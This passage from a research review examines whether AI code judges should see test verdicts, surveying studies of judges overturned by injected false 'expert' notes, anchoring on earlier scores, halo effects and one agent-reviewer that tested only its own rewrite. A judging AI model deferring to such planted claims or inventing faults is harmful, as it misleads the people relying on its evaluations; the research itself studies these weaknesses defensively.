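With only the notes, the reviewers that caught more faulty patches also rejected more acceptable ones. The official results ended this trade-off for five of the six, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS 120B judged all 122 patches correctly. The exception, Qwen 2.5 72B, still rejected nearly half of the acceptable patches, possibly because its prompt was one of the two that kept the unchecked warnings.

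These scores are weak evidence of how well the reviewers judge patches, because the official tests also defined the right answers. The reviewers were instructed to reject a patch if the relevant tests had failed, and to accept it if the tests had passed and they saw no concrete obstacle. A short program that followed the test results would have judged all 122 patches correctly. Two of the six reviewers matched that result, and the other four did worse.

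A judge used in this way repeats the program's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed official tests, but a reviewer in this experiment would have lost marks for rejecting such patches.

Guo and colleagues call the result an upper bound because developers do not have official tests for new work. Where a clear test result does exist, they recommend a mechanical gate, in which code acts on the result directly and a model reviews only the unresolved cases. This would avoid errors like those in a separate set of 61 correct patches, where Llama 3.1 8B rejected ten after misreading a statement that the tests had passed. In one case, it apparently mistook the issue's description of the original bug for a test result.

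One clear advantage of test results over a judge's own reading is that they do not depend on how the code looks or how someone describes it. Guo and colleagues cite *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) for the finding that judges of code reverse their verdicts after edits that leave the code's behaviour unchanged. They also cite SEVRA-Bench (2026), in which misleading descriptions led review models to approve changes that undid security fixes.

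### Partial tests and worked examples

To see what a developer could achieve without official tests, Guo and colleagues had a language model write a test for each patch. They kept the test only if the original code failed it because the requested behaviour was missing. The system then accepted the patch if the patched code passed the test and rejected it otherwise. Other checks caught empty patches and errors that patches had introduced. Llama 3.1 8B reviewed the remaining patches.

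The system was right 82% of the time when it rejected a patch for failing a generated test, but only 30% of the time when it accepted one for passing. About 30% of the patches in this set that changed any code were acceptable, so passing a test gave almost no information about whether a patch was acceptable, and failing one gave only a little more.

If a sound test fails, something is wrong, but a pass proves only that the tested behaviour works. For one Django issue, the patch passed a generated test that covered only part of the required behaviour, then failed the official tests. A test checking that parse_date rejects 30 February would also pass and miss the bug affecting the year 1900. Failures can mislead too, because some of the generated tests checked for behaviour the issue didn't require.

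The whole system rejected 76% of faulty patches but also 66% of acceptable ones. Llama 3.1 8B caused 19 of the 21 wrong rejections. Irrelevant output also easily misled it. During development, it rejected four of five correct patches because of an execution error unrelated to the patch.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* tested giving a judge evidence it could inspect. Six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewed short Python and Java programs against written requirements. In one condition, they also saw the results of running each program on the examples printed in its requirement. Each result listed the value the program returned, the expected value and whether they matched.

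Test results made little difference. The models wrongly rejected 16.0% of correct programs without them and 14.4% with them, a fall of 1.5 percentage points when the study compared the same reviews directly. They accepted fewer than 1% of faulty programs without the results, and that rate fell by half a point with them. The study then found real bugs in many of the programs labeled correct. With corrected labels, test results reduced wrong rejections by only 0.4 points, and the margin of error included zero.

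The test results had only a small effect on the verdicts, which may have been appropriate. These programs were short enough for a model to work out the examples by reading the code, so the results often added no information. They also could not show whether a program worked on other inputs. The study eventually found valid inputs on which 79 of the "correct" programs failed, including cases of integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the program to store. A model that had noticed such a fault should not have changed its verdict just because the printed examples worked. On the programs labelled correct, the results turned 96 rejections into acceptances but also 57 acceptances into rejections.

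Stronger models did not clearly benefit more from seeing test results. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected correct programs 2.4 percentage points more often when it saw the results, although some of its answers with and without the results came through different software. Qwen 3.7 Plus showed no change.

A judge that can run code may still not test the response. In the same study, a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed 300 programs and was allowed to run Python. It ran commands in 171 of the reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own corrected version of the program. Those runs could show that the correction worked, but not that the original was broken. The agent rejected the program in all 171 reviews where it ran commands. Across all 300 reviews, it rejected 18.2% of the correct programs.

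*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* also describes the experiment that comes closest to giving a judge a bare verdict about code. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) told two judges that all tests had passed and found no significant effect on their assessments of patches. The statement may still have had an effect, and the experiment did not include telling judges that a test had failed. If a judge already assumes that a submitted patch has passed its tests, being told so would add nothing, but being told that a test had failed might change its assessment.

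### False verdicts and judges with tools

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that can check the facts ignore a false verdict. The four judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. They decided whether AI agents had completed tasks from five datasets, which covered databases, file management, web research, terminal commands and software issues. The datasets' own checks provided the correct verdicts for comparison.

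Each judge assessed a task three times, and the majority verdict counted. The judge then assessed the task three more times with a one-sentence note that contradicted that verdict. The note stated, without giving evidence, that a domain expert had reviewed the agent's work and confidently determined that it met all the requirements, or that it failed to meet some of them.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy when a note contradicts only correct verdicts | Accuracy when a note contradicts every verdict |
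|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without a note and the least accurate with a false one. Its average over the five datasets, weighted equally, was 40%. Rates for single datasets varied much more, from 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on software issues to 77% for Qwen3 235B on database tasks, although the 77% is based on only 47 verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 may have had an advantage on the software issues because it had done the work under review.

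The last column includes the gains from notes that happened to be right. When a judge's original verdict was wrong, a note contradicting it was right, and judges often corrected themselves. For Sonnet 4.6, these corrections offset the errors that false notes caused.

The judges often had the evidence they needed. In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work. With a note reporting failure, it ran similar checks, wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, and then deferred to the expert. Brown and colleagues had three language models classify the reasons for harmful reversals. In 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it, as in this example.

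In other cases the judge invented a fault. One task asked for three different, non-empty text-editing macros (saved sequences of commands). The agent supplied them, and they produced exactly the required output. After reading that an expert had found the work inadequate, the judge marked it down because two of the macros were not "meaningful", which the task did not require.

The Claude judges were somewhat more likely to give in on tasks where they had taken more steps to investigate, while the two open-weight judges were less likely to. This was only a correlation, and harder tasks may both require more steps and leave a judge less certain.

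### Source, wording and direction

The note in that experiment was unusually forceful. An automated system would more likely report that a program had found a fault. To see how much the wording mattered, Brown and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.6 agents' failed attempts with a list of seven or nine types of error, and asked which types each attempt contained. They then added a note claiming that the attempt contained all of them. If Sonnet marked two of seven types without the note and four with it, the effect was 40%, because it had marked two of the remaining five.

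| What changed in the note | Version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | No source named | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier language-model judge | 38% |
| Certainty, with an automated checker as the source | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |

A claim from an automated checker influenced the judge less than one from a person, but still led it to mark more than half of the remaining errors. Asking the judge to verify the errors, instead of telling it they were present, reduced the effect to between 22% and 24%. A claim from an expert had a larger effect in the system prompt, which holds the judge's general instructions (77%), than in a message at the end of the agent's record (43%).

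These percentages measure influence rather than mistakes, because the attempts had failed and some of the errors the judge added may have been real. Brown and colleagues also tested the wording on only one judge.

In a separate test with all four judges, even a note whose writer admitted to only skimming the work overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the confident expert's note.

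The direction of the claim also mattered, as the share of correct verdicts that each kind of false note overturned shows:

| Type of task | False report of failure | False report of success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| File management | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal commands | 28% | 5% |
| Software issues | 21% | 36% |

On most tasks, judges were easier to turn against good work than in favour of bad work. If a faulty test wrongly fails parse_date, a judge can usually find something in the code to criticise. Software issues were the exception. Brown and colleagues suggest that the agents' records in that dataset often contained passing tests, which would make a false report of failure harder to believe. They also suspect that models may have seen this widely used benchmark in training.

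### Warning the judge

The simplest defence is to tell the judge not to trust stated verdicts. Brown and colleagues added one line to Sonnet 4.6's instructions, saying that any earlier review might be unreliable and that the model should reach its own conclusion from the evidence. False notes then overturned 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%, but true notes also corrected fewer of its wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%.

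Three other defences worked less well. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each requirement reduced harmful reversals only to 16%, and helpful ones to 19%. Detailed guidance based on the judge's past mistakes reduced harmful reversals to 8% and helpful ones to 13%. With a second pass that rejected unsupported findings of failure, the rates were 16% and 29%. The researchers knew what kind of note the judge would see when they wrote the one-line warning and the detailed guidance, so both might work less well against an unexpected kind of note.

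Some of the corrections that the warning prevented did not reflect good judgment. Across the four judges, about a third of the helpful reversals happened because the note led the judge to make a new and decisive check. In one case, the judge needed a web page that was blocked. Without the note, it assumed that the agent's claim about the page was true, but with the note, it found an archived copy that proved the claim false. In 29% of helpful reversals, the judge deferred to a note that happened to be right. In the rest, it reconsidered evidence it already had.

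### Earlier scores

An earlier score can influence a judge even when the prompt never says that the score is correct. In the experiment in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight models repeatedly rated the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and listed a random earlier score, always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings in that condition, with average drops ranging from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate also fell by 22 percentage points.

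The drop averaged only 0.05 points for code reviews, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. This may be because code gives a judge firmer grounds for its rating, but the experiment included only five code reviews. The judges also never saw an earlier score above the pass mark, so the experiment did not test whether a high one would raise ratings.

On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also listed an earlier score. Whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. The judge seems to have responded here to the fact that the text had received a failing score, which is close to what the judge would learn from a bare verdict.

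Warning GPT-4.1 to disregard the history did not help when it scored a summary. Its rating fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Telling it to assess each criterion step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points.

The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories. On 219 messages, seeing a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label. A warning that works for one kind of judgment therefore may not work for another.

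### True records with gaps

A true verdict can still mislead a judge. Suppose parse_date's test suite had no test for the year 1900. The statement "all tests passed" would be true, but a judge might take it to mean that the function handled leap years correctly and stop looking for the bug.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied a similar problem with internet standards. Each question asked which document specified a particular subject on a given date. Some answers cited a document that a newer one had already replaced, and the judge had to notice this. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other. In most conditions, it also saw a line from a record of which documents were still in force.

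With a correct record, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements, so the record listed 24 outdated documents as in force. The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
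|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer errors with the incomplete record than with no record. Judges did little better with the true line "no replacement recorded" than with the false statement that the document was in force. Deleting a second random set of replacements, half of which were also in the first set, produced a similar drop.

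The judges did not comment on most of the errors they missed, but they had sometimes detected a problem. When the researchers added an option to report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 errors. No other judge used it more than three times.

For all the judges except Gemma, warning that the record was unverified or incomplete restored most of the lost catches. It also restored false alarms. In 48 other cases, a newer document had updated the cited one without replacing it, so the citation was correct. When the record came without the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to none of these citations. With the warning, it objected to eight, the same number as with no record. The warning seems to have made the judges rely on the documents instead of the record, without making them better at weighing one against the other.

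Shah and colleagues mention a study closer to code, in which Liu and Gao (2026) gave code-auditing models false assurances from static analysis. The models found fewer faults, and instructions in the prompt did not reliably restore their performance.

For parse_date, a list of the tested inputs would be more useful than the statement that all tests passed, because the judge could see that no test involved a century year. None of these experiments compared a bare verdict with full test output on the same responses, so it is still unknown how much such a list would help.

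### Why the findings differ

Part of the difference comes from how often a claim contradicted the judge's verdict. Brown and colleagues wrote every note to contradict the verdict, so every trial gave the judge a reason to change it. The worked examples that barely affected the six code reviewers would often have confirmed what the reviewers could already see. In everyday use, an accurate test result will usually match a capable judge's verdict and so leave it unchanged.

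The studies also measured different things. Guo and colleagues counted agreement with the tests as success, and Brown and colleagues counted how often judges abandoned a correct verdict. The study of earlier scores measured how much ratings shifted for texts with no official right score. None of them isolated how a test result affects style scores.

Instructions and wording also affect how judges use this evidence. Guo and colleagues instructed reviewers in their prompt to treat official results as decisive. A tentative claim from an automated checker had about a third of the influence of a confident one. These factors may help explain why some judges ignored wrong reference answers while others followed them.

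Judges tended to defer to the claims in both experiments, and the most important difference is whether those claims were true. Guo and colleagues' test results were right by definition, so deferring to them helped. Brown and colleagues' notes contradicted judges that were right about three quarters of the time, so most of the notes were false and deferring to them did harm.

A formula shows how much accuracy a judge gains or loses by deferring. Let P be its accuracy on its own and v the share of stated verdicts that are true. A false verdict overturns a share h of its correct judgments, and a true one corrects a share g of its wrong judgments. If the stated verdict's errors are unrelated to the judge's, and a verdict that agrees with the judge changes nothing, its new accuracy is

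P′ = P − P(1 − v)h + (1 − P)vg

For Claude Opus 4.7, Brown and colleagues' figures give P = 0.763, h = 0.384 and g = 0.647. Stated verdicts would have to be right about 66% of the time to avoid lowering the judge's accuracy. If they were right 95% of the time, as a good test suite might be, its accuracy would rise to 89%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 deferred less, so its accuracy would rise only from 75% to 82%. These are rough estimates, since a judge may defer less to a program than to an expert. But both judges would still be less accurate than the program alone, which supports Guo and colleagues' advice to let code act on a clear result.

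The formula also suggests when to warn a judge not to trust stated verdicts. If we apply it to the results of the one-line warning and assume the judge is right 75% of the time on its own, the warning improves accuracy only if fewer than about 68% of the stated verdicts are correct. If 95% are correct, the warning would lower accuracy by almost four percentage points.

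## Whether knowing correctness changes scores for style and reasoning

The case for a blind judge assumes that knowing whether a response is correct distorts the judge's other scores, but some changes to those scores are justified. A judge that sees that parse_date returned 1900-02-29, a date that doesn't exist, should lower its score for the accuracy of the explanation. We can identify a distortion only if we know how much the correctness result should change each score.

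### How much a verdict should change a score

A wrong final answer is evidence of an error in the reasoning, because sound steps from true premises lead to a true conclusion. A right answer is weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound, since flawed reasoning can reach it by luck. For example, someone who mistakenly believes that every fourth year is a leap year will correctly conclude that 29 February 2024 exists.

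Suppose a judge starts with a probability v that the reasoning is sound, and flawed reasoning reaches the right answer with probability r. If sound reasoning always succeeds, then

P(sound | right answer) = v / (v + (1 − v)r)

With v = 0.7 and r = 0.3, a right answer raises the probability from 70% to 89%, while a wrong answer lowers it to zero. On a yes-or-no question, where a guess is right half the time, a right answer raises the probability only to 82%.

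A wrong answer does not justify a low mark for every part of the reasoning. If one step out of ten is wrong and the judge can't tell which, each step still has a 90% chance of being sound, so the judge can call the whole argument invalid but has no grounds for calling most of the steps bad.

Knowing whether a single response is correct should barely change its style score, as the two versions of parse_date show. Across many responses, though, correctness and readability may be correlated, because a stronger model may be better at both. A judge that cannot assess readability might then agree with experts more often by giving higher scores to responses that passed. But it would be wrong about the responses for which a second grader is most useful, such as working code that is hard to read.

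### Broken reasoning behind a right answer

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defined and tested fallacy oversight, the tendency to overlook bad reasoning when the final answer is right. In its example, two answers both conclude that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, but one gives the valid reason that 0.8 is greater than 0.11 and the other gives the invalid reason that 3.8 has fewer digits. The six judges tested scored between 0.917 and 0.985 on a measure of resistance to this bias, where 1 is the best possible result.

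In October 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* repeated the test with newer judges. It used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the clearer answer so that its reasoning made no sense but its conclusion stayed the same. A judge that had preferred this answer should now prefer the other one. The share of flaws that a judge overlooked, after allowing for chance, is

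E = R + K − 1

where R is the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the rewrite, and K is the share that stayed the same when the judge saw the original pair twice. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, R was 0.11 and K was 0.99, so it overlooked about 10 flaws in 100.

| Judge | Flaws overlooked per 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 |
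| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 |

Current judges therefore catch most flaws of this kind, but the flaws tested were easy to spot. For example, one rewritten answer calculated the price of a pen using unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. A judge that notices such an obvious flaw could still miss a plausible mistake, such as the faulty leap-year rule.

The test also cannot show that the right answers caused judges to miss the flawed reasoning, because every answer in it was right. Showing that would require evidence that judges caught the same flaw more often when it led to a wrong answer. The judges also chose the better answer overall, on criteria that included helpfulness, depth and creativity, and did not score reasoning separately.

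### How reasoning changes verdicts on the answer

Seeing the reasoning can also change a judge's verdict on the answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten judges decide whether answers were correct, with and without the reasoning that led to them. The judges had no reference answers. The table gives results for five of the judges on 500 factual questions. Qwen3-8B, the model that answered the questions, got 23.2% right. The percentages in the table are shares of all 500 answers.

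| Judge | Wrong and accepted, answer only | Wrong and accepted, with reasoning | Right and rejected, answer only | Right and rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0% | 70.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 65.8% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.6% | 18.0% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.0% | 5.8% | 2.2% | 10.2% |

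Seeing the reasoning made the weaker judges accept more wrong answers. The stronger judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used it to find mistakes but also rejected more correct answers. However, when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept a wrong answer.

In another experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, which made it less fluent but not false. Nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, even though it had not changed. Inserting false statements instead had a larger effect.

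These results suggest that a judge that isn't told whether parse_date works may guess from how well the explanation reads. If that guess affects its score for clarity, fluent writing counts twice, once directly and once through the guess that the code is correct. Tu and colleagues did not collect scores for clarity or style, so they tested only whether the writing affects the guess.

### Halo effects in model judges

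Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much a judge's scores on different criteria reflect a common impression. Twelve models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. The models scored all five criteria of the exam's rubric in a single call. Sunkavalli published the hypotheses and most of the analysis plan before collecting the data.

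A good writer tends to do well on every criterion, so correlated marks alone do not prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each mark from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty, then subtracted the prediction from the actual mark. The halo measure is the correlation between these differences across criteria. It is positive if a judge that marks an essay higher than predicted on one criterion tends to do the same on the others.

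This correlation ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, with an average of 0.26. It is still unclear whether this is worse than in people. In the planned comparison, which used different essays and rubrics for people and models, the models' correlations were at or above the range for trained raters. Sunkavalli then had the models mark the same English essays as two trained raters, on the same criteria, and the models' correlations were lower than the raters'. The median for the models was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, while the two raters had correlations of 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The measure also depends heavily on how the statistical model is fitted. When Sunkavalli fitted it to the human marks alone, the same raters' correlations fell to between 0.00 and 0.26.

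Marking each criterion in a separate call reduced the halo in an exploratory test with six cheaper models. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. This is good evidence for using separate calls, which a criterion-by-criterion design requires. Some halo remained, however, and a judge that reads the whole essay for every criterion can still form the same general impression each time.

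The audit does not show that correctness causes the halo. An essay has no test suite, and the overall impression that influences its separate scores could come from its length, its vocabulary or the judge's agreement with its argument.

A smaller halo effect also does not guarantee more accurate scores. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three language models apply rubrics to material from seven benchmarks, either one criterion per call or the whole rubric in one call. The study mainly compared these judges with cheaper models that return probabilities instead of text, and it reached the same conclusions with both methods. On all seven sets of material marked mostly on graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels, with either method. Separate calls evidently did not remove the judges' shared errors. They cost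 about 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric calls for two of the judges and 1.2 times as much for the third.

Human labels can also mix criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch report that in HelpSteer2, one of the seven benchmarks, correctness labels correlate at 0.94 with overall helpfulness labels. Part of this correlation may be legitimate, because unhelpful answers are often wrong. But if a judge's assessment of correctness influenced its helpfulness scores, those scores would match such labels well, and a researcher who relied on the labels could mistake that influence for accuracy.

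### Asking a model to set an outcome aside

A designer who shows the judge the verdict might tell it to ignore the verdict when scoring style. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether models can follow a similar instruction, using 90 everyday situations with two possible outcomes each. For instance, someone might leave a full cup on the edge of a table, and the cup might or might not fall.

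People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Jhang tested whether models' estimates would rise in the same way. Models estimated how likely an outcome was without knowing what had happened. In separate calls, Jhang told them that the outcome had occurred and asked what they would have predicted beforehand. Some of these prompts also told them to set the outcome aside.

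With the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two levels of reasoning effort) all gave lower average estimates than they had without knowing the outcome. The drop was at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model and setting. Removing the instruction raised the estimates by 3.93 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.85 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort. Both increases were smaller than the 5 points Jhang had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

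Overcorrection may explain the drop. A style judge that overcorrected would give slightly lower marks to code it knew had passed, so correctness would count for less than the designer intended. But Jhang measured probability estimates, and quality scores may behave differently. The models may also have seen the situations Jhang used in training, since they came from a public dataset.

Ye and colleagues had six judges score answers that a model had revised, with and without the revision history. Seeing the history changed each judge's average score by between 0.09 and 0.29 points, raising it for four judges and lowering it for two. Most of the averages were between 7 and 8.5. The history included the original answer, so it gave the judges something to compare the revision with as well as a reason to expect improvement. Ye and colleagues also note that the judges never mentioned the revision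 in their explanations. If a test result influences a judge in the same way, the judge's explanation may not reveal why the score changed.

### How little judges can tell about code quality

Spillover does more damage when a judge's quality scores contain little information to begin with. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, built a benchmark of 1,962 programs, many of which they created by having language models damage good code in controlled ways. Some changes introduced bugs. Others made the code worse without affecting what it did, for example by replacing descriptive names with single letters or duplicating code. Tests established which programs worked. An experienced programmer then scored each one from 0 to 5 according to how much repair it needed:

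| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ready to use |
| 4 | Works, but needs small improvements in quality |
| 3 | Works, but needs major restructuring |
| 2 | Needs a small repair before it works |
| 1 | Needs a major repair before it works |
| 0 | Easier to rewrite |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the programs using three published methods. To isolate code quality, Wang and colleagues took only the programs that worked and checked whether the judges could separate those that deserved a 5 from those that deserved a 3 or 4. They measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

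MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of good programs the judge called good, and TN is the number of poor programs it called poor. FP is the number of poor programs it called good, and FN is the number of good programs it called poor. A perfect judge scores 100%, and a judge that guesses scores 0%.

The judges' MCCs were between 5% and 15%. A judge that was right about 55 of 100 good programs and 55 of 100 poor ones would have an MCC of (55 × 55 − 45 × 45) / (100 × 100), or 10%. The simplest of the three methods did much better at deciding whether programs worked, with an MCC of 35% to 40%.

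Older metrics that compare a program's text with a reference program scored 25% to 33% on code quality. These scores may reflect the benchmark's design more than the metrics' ability to judge quality. Many of the poor programs were damaged versions of the reference programs, so a program's similarity to the reference would partly indicate how damaged it was.

Some of the judges' errors may have come from misjudging correctness. On this scale, a judge that wrongly treats a program as buggy must give it 2 or less, however tidy the code is. On programs worth repairing, the judges' average scores were 20% to 53% below the human average. The programmer who set the correct scores had the test report, but the judges did not. Showing them that the tests had passed might have prevented some of the low scores, which favours giving judges the test results.

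Both judges are also more than a year old, and newer models may assess quality better. But if a judge is this weak, seeing the verdict can affect its scores as much as the quality of the code does, even if the effect is small. Suppose a blind judge gives a high mark to 55% of good programs and 45% of poor ones, as in the example above, and that reading "passed" raises the chance of a high mark by five percentage points while reading "failed" lowers it by five. The verdict and the quality of the code would then each make a difference of ten percentage points.

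| Code quality | Chance of a high mark after "passed" | Chance of a high mark after "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 50% |
| Poor | 50% | 40% |

The test result now affects the mark as much as the code's quality does, so good code that failed its tests is no more likely to get a high mark than poor code that passed. If a judge gave high marks to 90% of good programs and 10% of poor ones, the same five-point shifts would make little difference to its marks.

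### An experiment that would test spillover directly

None of these studies kept the response fixed, changed only the stated verdict on correctness and asked for a style score. The closest is a test in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that added a sentence claiming that between 60% and 90% of people preferred the worse of two answers. The five judges from 2026 changed only 1 to 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because a judge has good reason to discount popular opinion, and the judges picked an overall winner rather than scoring style. The false notes in *Grounded but Not Immune* had much larger effects, but on judgments of correctness.

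A direct test could use 200 pairs of programs with explanations. Each pair would contain a working program and a copy with a small bug, like the two versions of parse_date. Several programmers would rate how readable the code is and how clear the explanations are without knowing the test results, since outcomes can bias people too. A separate group of experts would use the full test output to judge how accurate each explanation is and how sound its reasoning is.

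The judge would score each criterion in a separate call. For each call, the researchers would randomly choose whether the prompt contained the true verdict, the false one or none. With enough calls, every program would be scored under all three conditions, which is possible because the model keeps no memory between calls.

The experiment needs false verdicts because, if every verdict were true, only working code would be labeled "passed", and researchers couldn't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the code. A judge that finds the bug may disbelieve a false "passed", so the researchers should also report results separately for bugs the judge can and cannot find on its own.

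On a scale from 1 to 5, the experiment would estimate k₁, the spillover from the stated verdict, as

k₁ = (average score after "passed" − average score after "failed") / 4

Suppose readability averages 3.9 when the judge is told a program passed, 3.3 when it is told the program failed, and 3.8 when it is given no verdict. Then k₁ is 0.15, mostly because a "failed" verdict lowers scores. If the difference between a program's "passed" and "failed" scores had a standard deviation of one point, 400 programs would be enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.1 points, or k₁ to within about 0.025.

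The calls without a verdict would give k₂, the spillover into readability marks from the judge's own assessment of correctness. The working and faulty versions in a pair should be almost equally readable. If the judge still gives the working versions higher readability marks when it has no verdict, and the programmers do not, the gap between the judge's marks for the two versions, divided by four, estimates k₂.

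If seeing the verdict changes a judge's readability score for the same program, the change is suspect. A change in the score for the explanation's accuracy may be an improvement, so the researchers would need to check whether true verdicts bring those scores closer to the expert labels. They should compare them separately for working and faulty programs, because otherwise a judge could appear more accurate simply by giving higher marks to everything that passed.

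| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| True verdicts bring scores closer to the experts' on every criterion, including readability | Informing the judge |
| Verdicts change scores but do not bring them closer to the experts' on any criterion | Keeping the judge blind |
| True verdicts improve scores for accuracy and reasoning, but readability scores shift without improving | Deciding criterion by criterion |
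| Verdicts barely change any score, but blind readability scores already favour working code | None of the three, because withholding the verdict would not remove the spillover |

The experiment would be more useful to designers with two more kinds of prompt. One could tell the judge to ignore the verdict, which would show whether that instruction removes spillover or causes overcorrection. The other could replace the verdict with the full test output. If the full output improved accuracy scores more than the word "failed" did, without shifting readability scores any further, designers who wanted to inform the judge would have good reason to include it.

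## How combining the two scores limits or worsens double-counting

Spillover in the judge's score can change a result only through the rule that combines that score with the program's. Most systems that grade responses against a rubric use a weighted sum, which *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes as the default. The double-counting formula also assumed a weighted sum. Other rules block part of the spillover, and some training methods cancel more of it.

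### Four rules applied to parse_date

Suppose the repaired and the faulty parse_date both deserve 4 for readability. A blind judge gives each 4. An informed judge gives 4.5 to the repaired version, which passed all twenty tests, and 3.5 to the faulty one, which failed one test. On a scale from 0 to 1, marks of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 become 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875. If the verdict is pass or fail, the spillover k is 0.25.

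Correctness has a weight of 0.6 and readability 0.4. The gate adds the readability score only if every test passes. The cap limits the total to 0.5 if a serious test fails, and the leap-year test counts as serious here. The product doesn't use the weights. It converts each item to a 1 or a 0, with 4 as the pass mark for readability, and multiplies the results.

| Rule | Repaired, blind judge | Repaired, informed judge | Faulty, blind judge | Faulty, informed judge |
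|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Gate | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Cap | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the weighted sum, informing the judge increases the repaired version's lead from 0.03 to 0.13. Under the other three rules, the faulty version's total is the same whichever judge scores it. The lead still grows by 0.05 with the gate and the cap, because the informed judge gives the repaired version a higher score.

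Both the cap and the product still allow some double-counting. A cap doesn't change a total that is already below it, so a version that fails most of its tests can still lose marks twice. With the product, spillover affects the total only when a score is close enough to the pass mark to be pushed across it. If a working version deserves 3.7 for readability but the judge gives it 4.2 after learning that it passed, its total is 1 instead of 0.

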